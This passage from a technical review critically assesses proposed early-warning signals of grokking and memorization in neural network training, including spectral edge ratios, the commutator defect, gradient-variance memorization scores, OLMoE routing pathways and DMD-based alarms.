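In the same paper, Xu acknowledges that the ratios tracked earlier were not the largest. The largest was usually one position higher, at σ₁/σ₂ on TinyStories and σ₂/σ₃ on GPT-2. Xu suggests that the largest ratio marks a gap that has already settled, while the next one marks a direction that is still changing and therefore follows the loss more closely. This is possible, but Xu elsewhere recommends monitoring the largest ratio for collapse. With the largest ratio, the correlation on GPT-2 drops to 0.66 and neither the ratio nor the loss leads, while on TinyStories the loss leads by five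 window positions, or 1,000 steps.

The mathematical core of the theory is a standard result, the Davis–Kahan theorem. When the window moves and G changes by ΔG, the leading k directions turn by an angle θ that satisfies

sin θ ≤ ‖ΔG‖ / (σₖ² − σₖ₊₁²)

When σₖ and σₖ₊₁ are close, a small change can therefore rotate the directions a long way. Xu describes phase transitions in these terms. A closing gap makes a direction unstable, so progress along it stalls. An opening gap gives the model a new direction along which it can improve steadily. The contribution of one direction v to the change in validation loss at each step is

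−η·α·(v·∇L_train)·(v·∇L_val)

where η is the learning rate and α runs from 0 for an unstable direction to 1 for a stable one. The loss falls only if the two dot products have the same sign. A gap can thus open for a direction that helps the model memorize, and telling the two cases apart requires the gradient on validation data, which the singular values do not contain.

Tests of this formula gave mixed results. Xu compared the predicted importance of each direction with its estimated effect on the loss at nine points in one grokking run. With a window of W = 10, the correlation was 0.21, but leaving out α raised it to 0.76. Including α helped only with windows of 30 or more, where it raised the correlation from 0.63 to 0.75. Results on GPT-2 did not clearly support another prediction, that curvature should shrink the gap over time.

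### Singular values before grokking

If the method has an advantage over the loss, it should show up in grokking, where the training loss gives little warning. Xu cites a collapse of σ₂/σ₃ at step 1,400 in a run that grokked 1,700 steps later, at step 3,100. These figures come from Xu (2026). *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* trained small transformers on arithmetic modulo 97, and the figures are for one run on addition. The singular values are those of an attention weight matrix, not of the updates.

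In *Spectral Edge Dynamics Reveal Functional Modes of Learning*, Xu (2026) reports that the gap σ₂² − σ₃² for the updates shrank between its peak and the moment of grokking in all 12 runs that grokked, by a factor of 40 on average, but in only one of 24 controls. But the calculation ends at the grokking step, which an operator would not know in advance. The gap also depends on the size of the updates, so it would shrink 40-fold if every update became 6.3 times smaller, even with no change in their directions.

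In *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, Xu (2026) repeated the analysis on two other tasks. In SCAN, a model translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. In Dyck, it outputs the nesting depth of each parenthesis. The gap shrank again, by a factor of 33 on Dyck and 43 on SCAN, but the ratio, which does not depend on scale, did not change dramatically. The largest singular value of the attention matrix separated from the second-largest before grokking in the arithmetic runs, but after grokking on Dyck and SCAN.

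Some evidence suggests that the leading directions reflect the task. Xu slightly perturbed trained networks along these directions and recorded which inputs were most affected. For addition, the effect varied across inputs as a single-frequency wave, like those Nanda and colleagues found in their network. The same was true for multiplication once the numbers were in discrete-logarithm order. For a² + b², no single wave fitted the effect. These results support the idea that the directions matter for what the network computes, but they do not show that the directions are an early signal.

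### The random-walk objection

Many studies, including some of Xu's, apply principal component analysis (PCA) to the path of the weights. PCA finds the directions in which a set of points varies most. In the arithmetic runs, Xu found that one direction accounted for 68 to 83% of the variance in the attention weights and concluded that the weights evolve along essentially one dimension.

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein show that a path with no structure at all gives a similar picture. Consider a random walk of n independent steps in a space with far more than n dimensions. The steps have a flat power spectrum, but the positions are running sums of the steps, and summing amplifies low frequencies. This is the valley model of the theory section with zero curvature, so the eigenvalues for the positions are

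λₖ = 1/(2 − 2·cos(πk/n)) ≈ n²/(π²k²)

They add up to about n²/6, so component k has 6/(π²k²) of the variance. The first component has 61%, the second 15% and the third 7%. Plotted over time, the first component is half a cycle of a cosine, the second a full cycle, and so on. These few smooth curves look like orderly motion, although every step was random. A simulated walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions matched the formula closely.

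The result changes in a curved valley, where the walk eventually settles. It settles last along directions with little curvature, and after enough steps these directions dominate the components. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein also recorded the training of ResNet-50, an image classifier, on ImageNet. The components of its trajectory resembled those of a random walk with a drift.

The objection applies to positions, not to updates. The updates of a pure random walk have equal singular values, and therefore a spectral edge ratio of 1, so a random walk would not explain a large ratio. The objection does undermine inferring a special low-dimensional structure from a dominant component.

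Xu compared the arithmetic runs with random walks whose steps had the same lengths but random directions. The first component's share was 5 to 20 standard deviations higher in the runs, which rules out a pure random walk. Still, the observed 68 to 83% is not far above the 61% for a random walk, and a weak drift is enough to explain the difference. In a walk of 30 steps, about the number of snapshots in a run that groks at step 3,000, a constant drift with 4% of each step's squared length raises the share to 75%. The test therefore shows that the weights drift, which we would expect of any network that is still learning or shrinking under weight decay.

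Changes in the share over time are no more reliable a warning. On SCAN, the share kept rising through grokking. On Dyck, Xu reports that it peaked at step 600 in a run that grokked at step 2,900. But test accuracy in that run had already reached 95% by step 600.

### The commutator defect

Xu's most extensive evidence for early warning concerns the commutator defect, which measures how much the order of two gradient steps matters. Starting from the same parameters θ, take a step on minibatch A and then one on minibatch B, and compare the result with taking B first. Xu defines the defect as

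D = |θ_AB − θ_BA| / (|η·g_A|·|η·g_B|)

where g_A and g_B are the two gradients at the start. After the step on A, the gradient on B has changed by about −η·H_B·g_A, where H_B is the Hessian of the loss on B. Working this through for both orders gives

θ_AB − θ_BA ≈ η²·(H_B·g_A − H_A·g_B)

The defect is zero on a flat slope, where the Hessians vanish, and Xu uses it as a cheap measure of curvature.

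D can also rise without any change in curvature. The numerator is proportional to the size of the gradients and the denominator to its square, so if the gradients shrink tenfold while the Hessians stay the same, D grows tenfold. Gradients usually shrink as a network fits its training data, so D should rise somewhat after memorization. The Hessians may shrink as well, so smaller gradients may not explain the whole rise. A monitor would still have to record the size of the gradients alongside D.

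Xu dates the onset of the rise to the first step at which D exceeds both 20 and ten times its early value. In 12 runs on four arithmetic operations, the onset came 600 to 1,600 steps (mean 1,117) before test accuracy reached 90%. Runs on two harder operations never grokked, yet D still grew to 30 to 50 times its early value. D grew at least 500-fold in the runs that grokked, but the two groups looked alike early on, when a warning would have been useful.

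The alarm also missed many events. Training on four operations at six learning rates with three seeds gave 72 runs. Grokking occurred for all four operations at every learning rate, but only 43 of the 72 runs had a detectable onset. At the highest learning rates, grokking occurred within 1,000 steps and the defect gave no advance warning.

On Dyck and SCAN, the length of the warning depends heavily on the definition of grokking. Xu uses two definitions in the same paper, one requiring 98% test accuracy at three evaluations in a row and the other requiring 95% once.

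| Task and seed | Onset of defect | 95% reached | Lasting 98% reached | Warning before 95% | Warning before lasting 98% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck, 42 | 200 | 600 | 2,900 | 400 | 2,700 |
| Dyck, 137 | 200 | 1,400 | 4,400 | 1,200 | 4,200 |
| Dyck, 2024 | 200 | 1,000 | 7,500 | 800 | 7,300 |
| SCAN, 42 | 700 | 3,000 | 6,500 | 2,300 | 5,800 |
| SCAN, 137 | 1,700 | 4,000 | 7,000 | 2,300 | 5,300 |
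| SCAN, 2024 | 1,000 | 2,500 | 7,200 | 1,500 | 6,200 |

On average, almost three quarters of the longer warning came after the model had already reached 95%. In one extreme case, a Dyck run with a high learning rate, test accuracy first passed 98% at step 900, the same step as the defect's onset, but then oscillated until step 11,900. Under the stricter definition, this counts as 11,000 steps of warning.

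### A lead longer than the run

For SCAN, Xu fitted a law to the 11 runs with a detectable onset. If t is the grokking step, then

lead = 0.149·t^1.18

The fit explains 99% of the variance. Xu argues that because the exponent is above 1, the warning becomes proportionally longer in slower runs, where it is most valuable.

Above about 39,000 steps, however, the law gives a lead longer than the run. The slowest SCAN run grokked at step 115,000, with an actual lead of 112,000 steps. The formula gives a lead of about 140,000, which would put the alarm some 25,000 steps before training began. The corresponding law for Dyck, 0.239·t^1.132, also gives leads longer than the run above about 51,000 steps, and one of the runs used to fit it lasted 68,000.

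A simpler explanation of the data is that the onset comes early in training no matter when grokking occurs. On SCAN, the onset always came between steps 700 and 3,000, while grokking came anywhere from step 1,700 to step 115,000. If the onset came at a fixed step c and grokking at step t, the lead would be t − c. On logarithmic axes, that curve has a slope of t/(t − c), which is always above 1 and approaches 1 in long runs. We would therefore expect any event that happens early in training to give an exponent above 1 and a close fit, whether or not it is related to grokking.

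The law is also of little use for forecasting, because an operator sees the onset and has to predict the grokking step, for which the law can give two answers. For an onset at step 1,000, they are about 2,600 and 33,000. The data are just as ambiguous, since two SCAN runs with the same learning rate both had an onset at step 1,500, but one grokked at step 4,000 and the other at step 16,000.

Interventions partly support a causal link. On arithmetic, Xu prevented grokking by confining the gradient to the leading directions of the weights' path, but confining it to the same number of random directions also prevented it. Weaker confinement delayed grokking only when it used the leading directions. Pushing the weights in the direction of the commutator did not speed up grokking on arithmetic, but a similar push on Dyck roughly halved the time to grokking. On SCAN, Xu reports that added noise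 sped up grokking by 32%, to about 8,500 steps, but runs without intervention at the same learning rate elsewhere in the paper grokked at 6,500 to 7,200 steps.

Xu proposes measuring the defect every 100 to 500 steps and predicting generalization after it shows a sustained tenfold rise. Each measurement uses five pairs of minibatches and 20 forward and backward passes, so measuring at the shortest interval would increase training compute by about a fifth. The paper also reports no false positives in six control runs, but this means only that none of the controls grokked and doesn't show whether the defect stayed low in them.

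The arithmetic study had already been more cautious. Xu considered whether the defect and two other measurements could together predict which runs would grok, and found that they could not. One of the other measurements, the share of the commutator outside the leading directions, was practically 1 in every run. The other, the alignment between the updates and the commutator, was noisy and overlapped between groups. The defect itself separated the groups only in retrospect, and it grew at a comparable rate when models were trained on the same operations without weight decay and did not generalize. Xu suggests that local measurements of curvature may never be enough, because grokking also depends on the strength of regularization and on whether a general solution with small weights exists.

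## Comparisons of memorization and generalization

Xu could not predict which arithmetic runs would grok, partly because the commutator defect also rose in networks that only memorized. Studies comparing memorization with generalization address three questions: whether a run is only memorizing, which training examples a model has memorized, and when it moves from memorizing to generalizing.

Researchers have done little to test frequency analysis over training time on any of these comparisons. For whole runs, the main attempt is the activity measure of Tikeng Notsawo and colleagues, who gave no threshold or error rate for it. Lee and colleagues linked fast-varying gradient components to overfitting, but did not compare the gradient spectra of memorizing and generalizing runs. For individual examples, researchers have tested the total power of a gradient series, but not how that power is distributed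 across frequencies. The largest study of the transition from memorization to generalization did not use gradient frequencies.

### Runs that only memorize

The most direct comparison of update spectra comes from Xu's runs on arithmetic modulo 97. The 12 runs that grokked, three for each of four operations, used a weight decay of 1.0. Xu repeated them without weight decay as memorization-only controls, but one control grokked late, at step 41,700.

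Xu measured a version of the spectral edge ratio over windows of ten updates. When choosing the largest ratio, Xu weighted each ratio by its larger singular value to avoid selecting a ratio between two tiny values. The table gives the average ratio early in training.

| Operation | With weight decay (grokked) | Without weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 1.40 | 2.72 |
| Subtraction | 1.31 | 2.62 |
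| Multiplication | 1.41 | 2.85 |
| a² + b² | 1.47 | 3.12 |
| All 12 runs | 1.40 | 2.83 |

Updates were more concentrated in the memorizing runs than in the others, with no overlap in values between the two groups. This is the reverse of what we would expect if low rank meant generalization. If the chosen ratio is σ₁/σ₂, the drift formula from the previous section implies that a shared direction made up about 41% of the squared length of each update in the memorizing runs and 9% in the others. Xu's explanation is that memorization gradients nearly all point the same way, while building a general solution spreads the updates over several directions.

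But the two groups also differ in weight decay, which could produce the gap by itself. Once a network has fitted its training data, it can lower the loss further by enlarging its weights, which makes its correct answers more confident. Training therefore pushes the weights steadily outward, and weight decay counteracts this growth. In the drift formula, cancelling 63% of the length of the shared drift lowers the ratio from 2.83 to 1.40, even if the network learns the same thing.

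Mehendale and Chopra (2026), in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, show that weight decay can change a singular value spectrum without much effect on generalization. They trained a multilayer perceptron on addition modulo 97 and measured the effective rank of its weights, which is the number of equally strong directions that would give the same entropy. Raising the weight decay from 0 to 0.1 delayed grokking only slightly, from step 12,700 to step 13,400, but reduced the late fall in effective rank from 14.9% to 0.5%. Late in training, gradient descent also pushed the weights more and more directly outward. These spectra describe weights rather than updates, so they make the objection plausible but don't prove it.

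Some evidence suggests that direct cancellation is not the whole explanation. *The Lifecycle of the Spectral Edge* (Xu, 2026) splits the movement along the leading update direction into a gradient part and a weight-decay part. Before grokking, weight decay supplied about 2% of the squared movement on the Dyck task and 11% on SCAN. It would have supplied about 28% if it were cancelling 63% of a gradient drift along that direction. However, these are different tasks, and weight decay also acts indirectly, because smaller weights produce different gradients.

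At grokking, weight decay's share rose to about 95% on Dyck and almost 100% on SCAN. Xu attributes the widening of the gap after grokking to compression by weight decay, not to further learning. When Xu removed weight decay from a Dyck network that had already grokked, test accuracy ended at 97.3%, compared with 98.2% when weight decay stayed on.

A fair comparison needs runs with the same weight decay but different outcomes. Xu had such runs, since two harder operations never grokked at a weight decay of 1.0, but the table of update spectra omits them. Changing the random seed can also produce different outcomes. In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, a 2026 study of a 12,000-parameter model learning addition modulo 10, nine of ten runs with different seeds grokked at a weight decay of 0.1, and two of ten grokked without weight decay.

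Mehendale and Chopra came closer to this design with a transformer. At a weight decay of 1.0, 14 of their first 15 seeds grokked within 25,000 steps. The effective rank of one layer's weights fell by about 60% in networks that grokked, but by only 15 to 23% in the remaining seed and in six memorizing runs with weaker weight decay. The remaining seed was the only control with matching weight decay, and it may have been slow, since other seeds took up to 21,000 steps to grok. The rank also fell fastest about 900 steps after test accuracy had reached 95%, too late to serve as a warning.

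Memorization can broaden a spectrum as well as narrow it. Bathula and Joshi (2026), in *Fisher Rank Inflation*, trained image classifiers on data with deliberately wrong labels. At each checkpoint they computed the last-layer gradient for every training example and measured the effective rank of the whole set. The effective rank rose while the network memorized the wrong labels and fell once it had fitted them. The peak was about 29 with clean labels and 97 when 60% of the labels were wrong.

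This is consistent with Xu's result because an update averages over examples. Suppose that 100 examples have gradients of equal size in 100 perpendicular directions, and that these gradients stay the same for ten steps. After subtracting their mean, the 100 gradients have an effective rank of 99. But each full-batch update uses the same average of all 100, so the ten updates share a single direction. Memorization can therefore look high-rank in a matrix of per-example gradients and low-rank in a matrix of successive updates.

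### Memorized examples

At the peak, between 69 and 96 of the 100 examples that contributed most to Bathula and Joshi's effective rank had wrong labels. A network can fit such an example only by memorizing it, but correctly labelled examples may need memorizing too. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) gives a widely used definition that covers both:

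mem(i) = P(correct on example i after training with it) − P(correct on example i after training without it)

An example's memorization score is near 1 if models get it right only when it is in their training data. Computing the score exactly requires retraining without each example in turn, so researchers look for proxies in the data recorded during a single training run.

One substitute is the variance of a gradient over training. If g(t) is a gradient entry at checkpoint t and G(k) is its Fourier transform over K checkpoints, subtracting the mean removes only the zero-frequency term. Parseval's theorem then gives

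variance = (1/K)·Σ (g(t) − mean)² = (1/K²)·Σ |G(k)|², summing the second expression over k = 1, …, K − 1

The variance is thus the total power away from zero frequency, divided by K. It does not depend on where that power lies, as these two series of four checkpoints show:

| Gradient at four checkpoints | Variance | Power at frequency 0 | Power at ¼ | Power at ½ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 1, 1 | 1 | 16 | 4 | 0 |
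| 3, 1, 3, 1 | 1 | 16 | 0 | 4 |

(The power at ¼ includes its mirror image at ¾.) The upper series could come from a mislabelled photograph that the network memorizes halfway through training, or equally from a blurred but correctly labelled photograph that it learns late by a general rule. The lower series could come from a photograph that the network keeps fitting and forgetting and has not memorized by the end. Both series have a variance of 1. An example that the network memorized before the first checkpoint might give 1, 1, 1, 1, which has a variance of zero.

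Agarwal, D'souza and Hooker (2020) introduced this kind of score for images in *Estimating Example Difficulty Using Variance of Gradients*. They took the gradient of the network's score for a class with respect to each input pixel, rather than the gradients used to train the network. They then measured how much the pixel gradients varied across checkpoints, averaged over pixels and adjusted for differences between classes. *Sexism Detection on a Data Diet* (2024) adapted the method to text by replacing pixels with input embeddings, the vectors that represent words.

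To test for memorization, Agarwal and colleagues shuffled 20% of the training labels in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and trained until the network fitted every example. The shuffled examples had significantly different scores from the rest (p < 0.001). With 50,000 images, though, a difference of about 4% of a standard deviation would reach that level, so the result is only weak evidence that the score can identify individual memorized images.

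Images with cluttered backgrounds or unusual viewpoints also received high scores, so the score detects difficulty more generally. Its meaning changed during training. Over the first three epochs, the network made fewer errors on high-scoring images because it was still learning the easy images. Over the last three, it made the most errors on high-scoring images.

Other substitutes use each example's loss. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations* describes a cumulative sample loss, which is the mean over all epochs and therefore the zero-frequency part that the variance discards. *CTRL* (2022) smooths each loss curve with a five-epoch moving average before sorting the labels into clean and wrong. The moving average is a low-pass filter, but *CTRL* does not use it to compare frequencies.

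*Free Record-Level Privacy Risk Evaluation Through Artifact-Based Methods* (Pollock, Shilov and colleagues, 2024) uses the interquartile range of each example's losses across epochs, which is the range spanned by the middle half of the values, to find examples vulnerable to membership inference. In membership inference, an attacker works out whether a model was trained on a particular example. On CIFAR-10, 92% of the 250 examples with the largest interquartile range were vulnerable to a strong attack, compared with about 10% of all 25,000 training examples. The method needs no extra models, whereas the attack can require hundreds. But the interquartile range, like the mean and the variance, stays the same if we shuffle the epochs, so it contains no information about frequency.

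### Memorized text

The examples a language model memorizes are not necessarily difficult ones. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) starts from evidence that memorized sequences tend to be those the model fits most easily. It measures how much the loss on a sequence drops after one gradient step on that sequence. It finds several routes to memorization, depending on this drop and on how well the model already fitted the text. A score based on persistent difficulty could miss text that the model memorizes easily.

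Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, followed memorization through the pretraining of Pythia, a family of open models. They counted a sequence as memorized if the final model, given its first 32 tokens, reproduced the next 32 exactly. They then split the change in a sequence's loss at each step into contributions from different parts of the update. Each contribution is

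−(size of the sequence's gradient) × (size of that part of the update) × (cosine of the angle between them)

A positive cosine means that this part of the update lowers the loss on the sequence.

In the one-billion-parameter model, memorized sequences aligned more strongly with the updates they produced than other sequences did. The average cosine was 0.3 to 0.4 for memorized sequences that appeared more than five times in the training data, about 0.25 for rarer memorized sequences, and 0.18 for sequences that the model did not memorize. Updates from other data tended to erase the more frequent memorized sequences, which may explain why the model needed repeated exposure to them.

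Eichin and colleagues tested prediction on 128 sequences, half of them memorized, using measurements from one checkpoint at a time.

| Model and step | Loss alone | Loss plus alignment and related measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters, step 10,000 | 84.4% | 90.6% |
| 6.9 billion parameters, step 10,000 | 77.3% | 88.3% |

The extra measurements corrected the predictions for a net 8 sequences in the smaller model and 14 in the larger one. This is useful evidence that gradients provide information beyond the loss, but the sample is small. The warning is also limited, because by step 10,000 the one-billion-parameter model already predicted more than 80% of the tokens in the memorized sequences. Eichin and colleagues had to simulate the updates without momentum because Pythia's public checkpoints lack the optimizer's state. They describe the predictor as a proof of concept.

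Their account of forgetting suggests a test that does use frequency. If the model forgets a sequence while training on other data and relearns it at each appearance, the loss on that sequence should rise and fall at the rate of repetition. A classifier that uses a single checkpoint cannot detect this oscillation.

### The change to generalization in OLMoE

Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, looked for the shift from memorization to generalization in OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts language model with seven billion parameters. At each layer of OLMoE, a router sends every token to a few of many small subnetworks, called experts. The researchers used ten evenly spaced checkpoints, and 10,000 training samples from each of mathematics, code, commonsense and chemistry.

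They counted a sample as memorized once its loss became low and stayed close to its final value. This is much weaker than Eichin and colleagues' verbatim recall. OLMoE saw most of its data only about once, so a sample could count as memorized before the model had trained on it. To measure generalization, they briefly fine-tuned each checkpoint to follow instructions and ran standard benchmarks. They then matched groups of training samples with similar benchmark questions. Accuracy on the questions rose after the loss on the matching samples had levelled off, and the delay was longer for samples that the model memorized later. They call this local grokking, because it happens at different times for different data.

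To track the shift from memorization to generalization without a test set, researchers recorded which experts in a mixture-of-experts model handled each training sample. Pathway distance is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sample's list of experts into another's. Pathway consistency measures how smoothly a sample's routing changes from one layer to the next. Pathway distance rose while the model memorized samples and fell afterwards, as related samples came to share experts. The table shows how each measure correlated with benchmark accuracy across checkpoints.

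| Domain | Pathway distance | Pathway consistency | Training loss | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | −0.95 | 0.92 | −0.04 | 0.48 |
| Code | −0.93 | 0.98 | −0.07 | 0.55 |
| Commonsense | −0.98 | 0.98 | 0.64 | −0.58 |
| Chemistry | −0.93 | 0.99 | 0.79 | −0.33 |

The pathway measures clearly tracked accuracy better than the loss did, but the correlations use only the few checkpoints after accuracy in a domain began its sustained rise. For mathematics, the rank correlation between distance and accuracy was −0.9487, exactly the value that four checkpoints in perfect order would give if two of them tied. With four points, the ordinary correlation of −0.95 narrowly misses significance at the usual 5% level. Any quantity that changes steadily during training, including the step number, would also correlate strongly with accuracy over these checkpoints.

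The measures take little compute, but the study does not show that they give advance warning. It compares routing and accuracy at the same checkpoints, and its definition of memorization uses the final checkpoint, which an operator would not have during training. The method also depends on experts, which most of the small models in earlier sections lack. Li, Fan and Zhou suggest constructing "virtual pathways" for models without them.

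Their records were too sparse for a frequency analysis of fast components. They report memorization at steps such as 125,000, 245,000, 490,000 and 615,000, which implies checkpoints about 120,000 steps apart. At that spacing, oscillations with periods shorter than about 240,000 steps cannot be resolved.

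## Detection tests that count false alarms

Few studies of early warning include enough negative runs to measure false alarms. In Xu's work on Dyck and SCAN, 15 of 16 runs grokked on one task and 12 of 13 on the other, leaving one negative run per task. Wang and colleagues tested their alarm on five runs that grokked and 12 that did not, and reported how often it went off in each group. Their method uses dynamic mode decomposition, which other researchers had already applied to network weights during training.

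### A linear rule for a nonlinear process

A training step turns the current weights into the next ones, w(t+1) = T(w(t)), and the rule T is nonlinear. Bernard Koopman introduced a way around this in 1931, which is to follow functions of the weights instead of the weights themselves. The Koopman operator U turns a function g into its value one step later:

(Ug)(w) = g(T(w))

U is linear even when T is not, because the later value of g + h is the later value of g plus the later value of h. For example, the rule x(t+1) = x(t)² is nonlinear, but ln x doubles at every step. But U acts on an infinite space of functions, and for a neural network, nobody knows in advance which of them behave this simply.

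DMD approximates U from data. It takes a list of measurements x(t) and finds the matrix A that best satisfies

x(t+1) ≈ A·x(t)

If the columns of X are successive measurements and the columns of Y are the same measurements one step later, the least-squares solution to Y ≈ AX is A = Y·X⁺, where X⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of X. Each eigenvector of A is a pattern, called a mode, and each step multiplies the mode by its eigenvalue.

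Suppose an eigenvalue is 0.7 + 0.7i. Its size is √(0.49 + 0.49) ≈ 0.99, so the mode shrinks by about 1% per step and takes about 69 steps to halve. A size above 1 would mean growth. The angle is 45°, an eighth of a full turn, so the mode repeats every eight steps, a frequency of 0.125 cycles per step. If the measurements came from checkpoints 200 steps apart, the same eigenvalue would mean a period of 1,600 steps and a halving time of about 13,700 steps.

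A single series with this eigenvalue might begin 1, 0.7, 0, −0.69, −0.96. No rule of the form x(t+1) = a·x(t) can produce it, because such a rule only allows steady growth, decay or sign flips. But the series does obey

x(t+1) = 1.4·x(t) − 0.98·x(t−1)

which is a linear rule for pairs of successive values. DMD can find it if each measurement is a delay vector, which stacks several successive values.

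DMD can also overfit. If each measurement contains a million weights and the record covers 100 steps, some matrix A will almost always reproduce the record exactly, whatever process produced it. Researchers therefore keep only a few modes. *CHASM* (2026), a method for detecting abrupt changes in a stream of data, updates the matrix with each new measurement and then reduces it to a few modes, so it need not store the whole record.

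### Predicting the weights

Early work used DMD to speed up training. In *Optimizing Neural Networks via Koopman Operator Theory*, Dogra and Redman (2020) fitted a separate linear rule to the weights entering each node of a network, then temporarily used these rules in place of the optimizer. For a network that solves differential equations, this was more than ten times faster than ordinary training over the same stretch. In the ten best-predicted networks, the median error was 0.4% of the distance the weights moved. The conditions were easy because the network trained on a fixed batch and most weights were already moving in nearly straight lines.

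Turjeman, Berkov and colleagues (2022) found in *The Underlying Correlated Dynamics in Neural Training* that DMD failed under more ordinary conditions. When they trained a small image classifier on randomly cropped and flipped pictures, ten modes could not reproduce the training, and 90 modes gave unstable oscillations. DMD also failed on ResNet-18 without any cropping or flipping. Other methods train a separate network to forecast the weights. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (2026) describes two of them: WNN, which replaces several gradient steps with a forecast from past weights, and NiNo, which also uses the connections between neurons.

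Predictability seems to depend on the stage of training and the part of the network. In *Leap+Verify*, McEntire (2026) trained two language models for 2,000 steps and called a checkpoint "chaotic" if the model's internal activations had changed a lot over the previous 50 steps. The model with 1.5 billion parameters was chaotic at 64% of checkpoints, and the one with 124 million at 4%. McEntire attempted predictions only at the calmer checkpoints. Extrapolating the weights linearly by five steps lowered the validation loss in at most 37% of attempts on the larger model and 24% on the smaller one. The thresholds came from the smaller model and the runs were short, so the comparison does not show that larger models are generally less predictable.

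McEntire also reports that extrapolating Adam's momentum gave losses more than 100 times too high. But the published formula omits the learning rate, which was at most 5 × 10⁻⁵. Without it, each predicted step would be at least 20,000 times too long, so the omission may explain the high losses, rather than momentum.

*Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (Wang, Tang and Qi, 2026) compared DMD with simpler predictors on image classifiers and on Pythia models with up to 410 million parameters. Biases and normalization parameters were more predictable than the large weight matrices. In the smallest Pythia model, most weights in these matrices reversed direction more often than they kept it when one 1,000-step update was compared with the movement over the next 5,000 steps. This is consistent with weights that have settled. A weight that jittered around a fixed point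 would keep its direction only about a third of the time if its positions at different checkpoints were independent. Groups of weights with much more predictable movement made up about 6% of the observations, and most of these groups changed during training. The paper describes its measures as retrospective because they compare each forecast with later movement.

### Eigenvalues as a monitor

Manojlović, Fonoberova and colleagues (2020), in *Applications of Koopman Mode Analysis to Neural Networks*, proposed stopping training when eigenvalues cluster around 1, on the reasoning that an eigenvalue of 1 belongs to a component that no longer changes. On a network that classifies handwritten digits, such eigenvalues appeared as the record grew from 50 to 500 epochs, but the researchers did not test a stopping rule.

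An eigenvalue near 1 can also mean slow progress. For gradient descent in a parabolic valley, the eigenvalue is 1 minus the product of learning rate and curvature, so it is close to 1 when the valley is flat or the learning rate is small. A network's training loss barely changes in the period leading up to grokking, so this rule could end the run before the network generalizes.

*Identifying Equivalent Training Dynamics* (Redman, Bello-Rivas and colleagues, 2023) compares training runs by their Koopman eigenvalues. Under certain conditions, two processes have the same eigenvalues exactly when a continuous, reversible change of coordinates turns one into the other. Renumbering a network's hidden units doesn't change the eigenvalues, so the method can compare networks whose weights look different.

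Redman and colleagues applied this to transformers learning modular addition. Some trained normally and grokked, while others, whose weight norm was held constant, generalized without the delay. The test losses looked alike over the first 100 steps, but the eigenvalues differed. The normal networks had a pair outside the unit circle, which indicates a growing oscillation, while the constrained networks had a pair on the circle. Redman and colleagues suggest that grokking may be identifiable before it happens. But the two groups also differed in the constraint, which whoever runs the training already knows about, and the eigenvalues may reflect only that difference.

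*Residual Koopman Spectral Profiling for Predicting and Preventing Transformer Training Instability* (Kim, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) applied DMD to the activations that pass from layer to layer in an untrained network, and used the result to predict whether training would diverge. Its risk score reached an AUROC of 0.995. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen diverging run gets a higher score than a randomly chosen stable one, so random guessing gives 0.5. However, 81 of the 84 networks without normalization layers diverged, and none of the 130 networks with them did. A score based only on whether a network has normalization layers, which is known before training, therefore gives an AUROC of 0.989.

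### An alarm based on output probabilities

Wang and colleagues trained small transformers on addition modulo 97, using 40% of the pairs, for up to 6,000 steps. Every two steps, they recorded the log-probability the network gave the correct answer on each of 100 fixed training examples. They summarized these 100 values by 19 quantiles, from 5% to 95%, which describe how the values are spread but not which example has which value. They then stacked several successive sets of quantiles into a delay vector ξ(t).

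They then divided training into windows of 500 steps and applied DMD to each. Keeping ten modes and starting from the window's first delay vector, they reconstructed the rest and measured the relative error:

residual = √(Σ|ξ(t) − ξ̂(t)|²) / √(Σ|ξ(t)|²)

Here ξ̂(t) is the reconstructed vector. The residual is low when a few steadily growing, shrinking or oscillating modes describe the window well, and it might be high when the network reorganizes. The alarm goes off when the residual exceeds ten times the run's baseline in two consecutive windows.

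The alarm takes the model's output as its input, so it does not test gradient spectra. It also does not use the frequencies that DMD finds. Wang and colleagues advise against interpreting the eigenvalues when the residual is high, because the linear rule no longer describes the data.

The linear fit captures some real structure. When fitted to part of a window and used to predict the next state in the rest, it had a relative error of 0.28 at a weight decay of 1, compared with 0.38 for assuming no change.

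But the residual can rise for other reasons. Once a network has fitted its training examples, their log-probabilities approach zero. The residual's denominator then shrinks too, so small fluctuations can produce a large residual. A fluctuation of 0.01 is 0.5% of a log-probability of −2 but 50% of one of −0.02. This may help explain why the residual peaked at 0.78 without weight decay, where networks did not grok within 6,000 steps, and at 0.68 with a weight decay of 1, where they did. Because of such cases, Wang and colleagues compare each run with its own baseline instead of a fixed level.

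### The held-out test

Wang and colleagues tested the rule on four random seeds that they had not used to choose it. They left out runs with a weight decay of 2, which generalized early. In the table, an alarm counts as a detection only if it came before test accuracy passed 99%.

| Alarm rule | Grokking runs detected | Other runs with an alarm | Median lead (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 5 times baseline once | 5 of 5 | 11 of 12 | 1,774 |
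| Above 10 times baseline in two consecutive windows | 4 of 5 | 6 of 12 | 1,068 |
| Above 20 times baseline once | 2 of 5 | 3 of 12 | Not reported |

The middle row shows the rule they chose in advance. It detected 80% of the grokking runs and had a false-alarm rate of 50%. These figures are very uncertain, with 95% intervals of 28% to 99.5% for detection and 21% to 79% for false alarms. Ten alarms assigned at random to the 17 runs would include at least four of the five grokking runs 28% of the time.

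The 95% interval for the median lead is 142 to 2,426 steps. Together with the other reported medians and intervals, this implies that the four detected runs had leads of about 142, 574, 1,562 and 2,426 steps. In the fifth run, the alarm went off 226 steps after grokking.

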